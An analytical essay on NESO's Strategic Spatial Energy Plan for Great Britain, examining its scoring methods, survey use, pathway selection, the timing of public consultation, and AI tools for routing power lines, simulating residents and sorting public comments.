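NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) Spatial evaluation feedback summary* (2025) says that NESO decided not to add extra buffers around constraints without clear policy wording and legal guidance. This is reasonable, because a technical body that invents a setback distance is making policy. But it means the model adds no extra buffer for a harm if no policy specifies a distance. Governments could use the house-price studies, which found losses around new pylons and turbines, to help set such distances.

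### Why NESO scored the effects

NESO compared five ways of handling spatial effects, including a cost-benefit model that would have valued environmental and social effects in money. It rejected that model for the first plan because such models cover a limited range of environmental effects, would miss effects without a price, particularly societal ones, and would have taken a lot of work to build. Given the Roskill Commission's trouble with unpriced losses, the decision seems fair, though scores also have problems.

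NESO's methodology compares whole plans by scoring cost and spatial impact from 0 for the worst plan to 100 for the best. GTC rescaled its power line routes similarly, and lost information about the size of the harm. The scale can also make a comparison depend on a plan nobody wants. Suppose costs range from £50 billion to £50.5 billion a year, and the least damaging plan has a spatial impact of 100.

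| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, £ billion a year | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Spatial impact | 140 | 105 |
| Cost score | 80 | 20 |
| Impact score if the worst plan's impact is 150 | 20 | 90 |
| Impact score if the worst plan's impact is 300 | 80 | 97.5 |

In the first case, Y beats X by 110 to 100 when the two scores are added. Including one terrible plan in the comparison raises the worst impact to 300, and X then wins by 160 to 117.5, although neither X nor Y has changed.

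One remedy is swing weighting, in which people state how much they value moving from the worst plan to the best on each scale, so they have to consider how far apart those plans are. NESO's methodology provides for swing weighting, or a method of comparing pairs, only if a plan seems undeliverable. It would be safer to use swing weighting whenever the scores help to choose between plans.

NESO calls these scores a measure of "deliverability", reasoning that projects with more impact tend to be harder to deliver. The scores avoid the worst feature of the Cerrell report because they measure what a plan would do to a place, not whether the neighbours can afford a lawsuit. But the assumption that impact makes delivery harder fails where people suffer a serious impact and have little power to object. If NESO later adjusted its scores to fit past planning refusals, it could bring that unequal power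 into the model.

### What the surveys can add

NESO ran two opinion surveys of more than 9,000 people and used 40 focus groups to check and explore the answers. It is also running 14 forums for groups with different interests. In the first survey, NESO asked how the country should balance financial cost, environmental damage, economic opportunities and local social value. It planned to use the answers to calibrate the societal scores and judge how the public might see each possible plan.

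A sample of 9,000 averages only about 14 people per parliamentary constituency in Great Britain. NESO planned to estimate local views using a statistical method called *multilevel regression and poststratification*. Analysts estimate how different kinds of people answer, then weight those estimates by how many people of each kind live in an area.

Suppose 70% of people over 60 object to turbines nearby, compared with 40% of younger adults. If 60% of adults in a district are over 60, the estimated share who object is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. In a district where 30% are over 60, it is 49%. This works even if nobody in either district took part. But if the younger district already has 200 turbines around it, its residents may be tired of them or used to them, and the estimate will reflect neither unless the analysts include existing turbines in their model.

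A random sample is a better source than the opposition records that Stokes and colleagues collected because it includes people who would never write to a newspaper or join a protest. Using it to choose sites still carries a risk. NESO suggested that its research might reveal opportunities to build in areas with high support, but residents may support a project because they expect real benefits, because they know little about it, or because they badly need the money. Planners should check which of these explains high support before treating it as a sign that a place is suitable.

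### Costs outside the plan

The cost model doesn't include environmental compensation or mitigation, because NESO lacked the data to estimate them nationwide. Where people supplied guidance, for example on replanting ancient woodland, NESO included it in the written advice on each option, so a minister can consider it even though the optimizer couldn't.

For residents, the larger omission is power lines. The model includes the cost of moving electricity between zones, but it does not distinguish between overhead, underground and undersea cables, and it leaves their routes to the network plan. NESO did compare the broad network needs of each option, but the location of wind farms largely determines where the country needs new lines, so choosing the farms first limits what the network planners can do.

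Suppose one option is £100 million a year cheaper than another but needs 300 more kilometres of overhead line. Gibbons and Tang estimated a loss of £2.5 million per kilometre at average housing density, so households near the lines would lose £750 million, or about £38 million a year at 5% interest. The cheaper option is still better on those figures. But if residents persuade the government to bury the lines, the extra cost is £2.4 billion to £6 billion, or £120 million to £300 million a year, and the other option would have been better. Which national plan is best can therefore depend on a decision made after the minister has chosen one.

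NESO has arranged several checks on its work. The accountancy firm PwC reviews the method and the programme, and the consultancy Accenture reviews how NESO developed the options, using test criteria that NESO prepared. These reviews can catch errors and departures from the method, but they are less likely to find a side effect that the method leaves out, because reviewers working from the same specification as the optimizer have little reason to look for it.

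### Six pathways and one choice

NESO calls its complete options "pathways". To produce them, it reruns the cost model with different inputs, such as a higher price for solar farms. Analysts discard runs that they consider too extreme, a judgement that NESO describes as inherently subjective. NESO then checks how often each element of the plan appears in the remaining runs. If a nuclear station appears in 12 of 20 runs, its robustness is 60%, but discarding five runs without it would raise the figure to 80%.

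Each of these reruns finds the cheapest plan for its own inputs, so comparing them shows how the plan would change if solar power cost more. The search for near-optimal alternatives that Brill and his colleagues proposed would instead show how different the plan could be if the country were willing to spend 1% more. Varying the land threshold comes closer to that search, but it finds only the alternatives that result from protecting the mapped features better.

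The original commission asked for a separate "low regrets" pathway of projects that would be useful in most plausible futures. In 2026, NESO and the governments dropped the separate pathway and agreed to identify such projects within each pathway instead. This allowed NESO to select six full pathways from a longer list.

NESO planned to send the six options to the energy secretary in a confidential report in summer 2026, with separate reports on their environmental effects and on what stakeholders had said. The energy secretary then chooses one, which becomes the draft plan for public consultation in early 2027. The choice was originally due at the end of 2025. *Beyond 2030* (2026), a NESO network report from June, gave the new date as later in 2026, but no choice seems to have been publicly announced by early December.

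The energy secretary makes the decision. In November 2026 this was Miatta Fahnbulleh, whose priorities were electrification and lower bills, according to Holder's *Miatta Fahnbulleh* (2026). A minister who wants lower bills might reasonably favour the cheapest pathway, but the public can't judge how much local harm she accepted for the saving unless it can see the other five pathways.

### Consulting after the choice

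The three governments specified in their commission, *Strategic spatial energy plan*, that the minister selects one pathway and the public is then consulted on it. NESO says it would need new instructions from all three governments to consult earlier. When NESO consulted on its method, one of the main themes in the 137 responses was a request for a say on the pathways before the minister chose one.

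There are practical reasons for waiting. Publishing six national maps could worry people in places that only one of them would affect, and lower house prices or set off land speculation there. The highway planners of 1944 had a similar reason for not committing to one route too early. It's also easier to comment on one definite plan than on six, each with a dozen or so technologies spread over 19 land zones. Officials may give franker advice in private, and the *SSEP timings letter to NESO*, from the energy department (DESNZ), stresses the importance of independent advice to ministers.

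NESO had also consulted four expert groups earlier on the spatial evaluation, representing environmental bodies, planners on land and at sea, and the energy industry. The groups met 20 times, produced 1,655 comments and helped to choose the data and the scoring. NESO consulted societal and campaign groups separately, through its forums.

Consulting the public after choosing a pathway arguably falls short of NESO's own standards. NESO has adopted the Gunning principles, a British test of fair consultation, the first of which requires consultation while a proposal is still at "a formative stage". A draft plan can be formative if the minister is willing to change it. But by the time the public sees this one, NESO will have prepared its main environmental assessments around the chosen pathway. Switching to another would mean repeating much of that work, so small corrections are much more likely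 than a new pathway.

Some groups also had more early influence than others. In March 2026 NESO asked members of its industry group for their views on the themes of the pathways, and Scottish Renewables' *SR Response* (2026) describes the joint reply from two trade bodies. Most residents could contribute only through general surveys or organizations that spoke for them. The societal forums are for groups with members in more than one region, which rules out a single village's association. NESO planned separate forums for areas that would host a lot of infrastructure, but it can't set them up until the modelling has identified those areas.

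The strongest objection to offering a single pathway is that models are incomplete, and people often reveal a missing cost by preferring a plan that the model ranks lower. Residents of a coastal county who are shown six pathways might favour the fourth cheapest and explain that the others would ruin a harbour that the model left out. If they are shown only one, they can only object to it, and their objection will look like a refusal to accept any burden.

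NESO will publish part of this comparison. Under its methodology, the environmental report accompanying the draft will assess the alternatives that went to the minister. NESO should also publish each pathway's cost, scores on every pillar and totals by zone with the draft. This would be too late to influence the minister's first choice, but people could use it to argue for a different one. If blight is a serious concern, NESO could publish the totals for large zones without detailed maps.

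### Routing software

The commissioner's report that proposed the national energy plan in 2023 also recommended making automated routing of power line corridors standard practice. Vendors now sell software for this, often marketed as AI. One example is Optioneer, from the Edinburgh company Continuum Industries. Like road alignment software, these programs score many possible routes, in this case on construction cost, engineering difficulty and effects on the environment and communities. What counts as a good route still depends on the customer's map layers and weights, as it did in the method that EPRI and GTC developed in Georgia.

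Vendors claim that their software saves time and money, but the time saved may be a small share of the whole project. If a program cuts a six-month route study to one month, it saves about 3% of the time on a power line that takes 14 years from first plan to completion. The saving could be larger if better routes attract fewer objections, but only a comparison of finished projects could show that. As with any least-cost path, a route is "better" only on the factors covered by the software's map layers.

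In October 2025 EPRI said that AI siting tools lacked independent evaluation and that it planned to test them. The design of these tests will matter, because EPRI's earlier test of the Georgia method had no independent measure of harm to residents.

A fairly simple test could show whether the software's routes harm things left out of its data. Testers could give the software every map layer except one, such as the views from people's homes, and then measure its routes on the missing layer. Suppose that on 20 past projects the software's routes cost 8% less than the engineers' and passed 10% fewer homes, but put towers in view of 30% more homes. An ordinary evaluation would include only the first two results. The third would show that engineers who visited the land had been protecting views that weren't in the software's data. If the software did as well as the engineers on the hidden layer,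 buyers would have much better reason to trust it.

### Learned layouts and simulated residents

Learning systems can also draw up plans themselves. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Yu Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a program to lay out land uses and roads. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher score. They represented a neighbourhood as a network of plots, and the program placed one element at a time. Its plans beat those of human experts on objective measures such as access to services.

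Those measures were also what the program had learned to improve. The experts may have been protecting something else, such as a street market or a quiet courtyard, and would have received no credit for it. The result shows that the program is good at the stated task, but it can't show whether the task left out something residents value.

In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), Zhilun Zhou and colleagues tried to include residents in planning by simulating them. One language model played a planner, and others played thousands of residents with different profiles. The planner drafted a land-use plan, groups of simulated residents discussed it while others listened, and the planner revised it. In tests on two areas of Beijing, the method outperformed the alternatives on measures of residents' satisfaction and inclusion, and outperformed human experts on access to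 services and ecology.

But the satisfied residents were also simulated. A language model given the profile of a retired woman with a bad knee will probably produce a request for a nearby clinic. It will have no information about the path behind her building flooding every spring unless somebody has written that down. Simulated residents could help planners find needs that are common to many places but have been forgotten. They are a poor substitute for real residents in finding local facts, and an agency that treated their approval as consent would be relying on the output of its own software instead of the agreement of real people.

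Language models can also write the optimization model. OptiMUS, which Ali AhmadiTeshnizi, Wenzhi Gao and Madeleine Udell described in 2024, reads a problem in ordinary language, formulates it mathematically, writes and runs the code, and corrects errors. Researchers usually test such systems on problems with known answers and count how often the systems solve them correctly.

That kind of test rewards a faithful translation of the brief, including its gaps. Suppose the utility in the fifteen-square grid asks for "the cheapest route from west to east". A system would get full marks for drawing the straight line through the homes. Another system might add a layer for homes without being asked, but if it set the weight too low, the line wouldn't move. The most useful response would be to ask who lives along the route before solving anything.

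None of these three experiments removed a harm to the community from the brief to test whether the system would identify it. Researchers could run such a test inexpensively by taking planning problems with a known harm, deleting every mention of it, and counting how often the system asks about it, adds it or warns that something may be missing. They would also need to count false alarms, because users would soon ignore a system that listed a hundred possible harms for every project. More capable models will probably do better on such a test, but higher scores on the existing tests don't establish that.

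### Sorting public comments

Public comments are one of the best ways to learn of harms that a plan has overlooked, and governments have begun to use AI to sort the comments. In May 2025 the UK government announced that Consult, a tool from its own AI team, had analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The government said the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Such tools could help planners a good deal, because tired officials reading thousands of letters also miss things.

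Agreement on themes is a weak test for siting, though. Suppose 2,000 people comment on a power line, and five of them mention a spring that supplies their water and appears on no map. A program could put all five under "general environmental concerns" and still be right about 99.75% of the comments. Even if the program identifies the spring correctly, the planner won't see it if the report leaves out themes with fewer than 20 comments. A campaign that sends 600 copies of the same letter, on the other hand, will produce a large theme, whose size reflects how well the campaign is organized more than how serious the harm is.

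People lose detail this way too. NESO's published summary of the feedback on its spatial evaluation reduces 1,655 comments to six themes. The summary explains broadly what changed, but someone who commented can't use it to find out what happened to their comment.

Planners can reduce the loss by asking the software to list, along with the most common themes, every comment that mentions a place, land use or kind of harm missing from the planning model's data. A language model is well suited to this search because it can compare each comment with the list of map layers. The planner should see those comments in full, with a note of who checked each claim and whether the planning model changed as a result, so that one accurate letter about the spring is enough to add it to the map.
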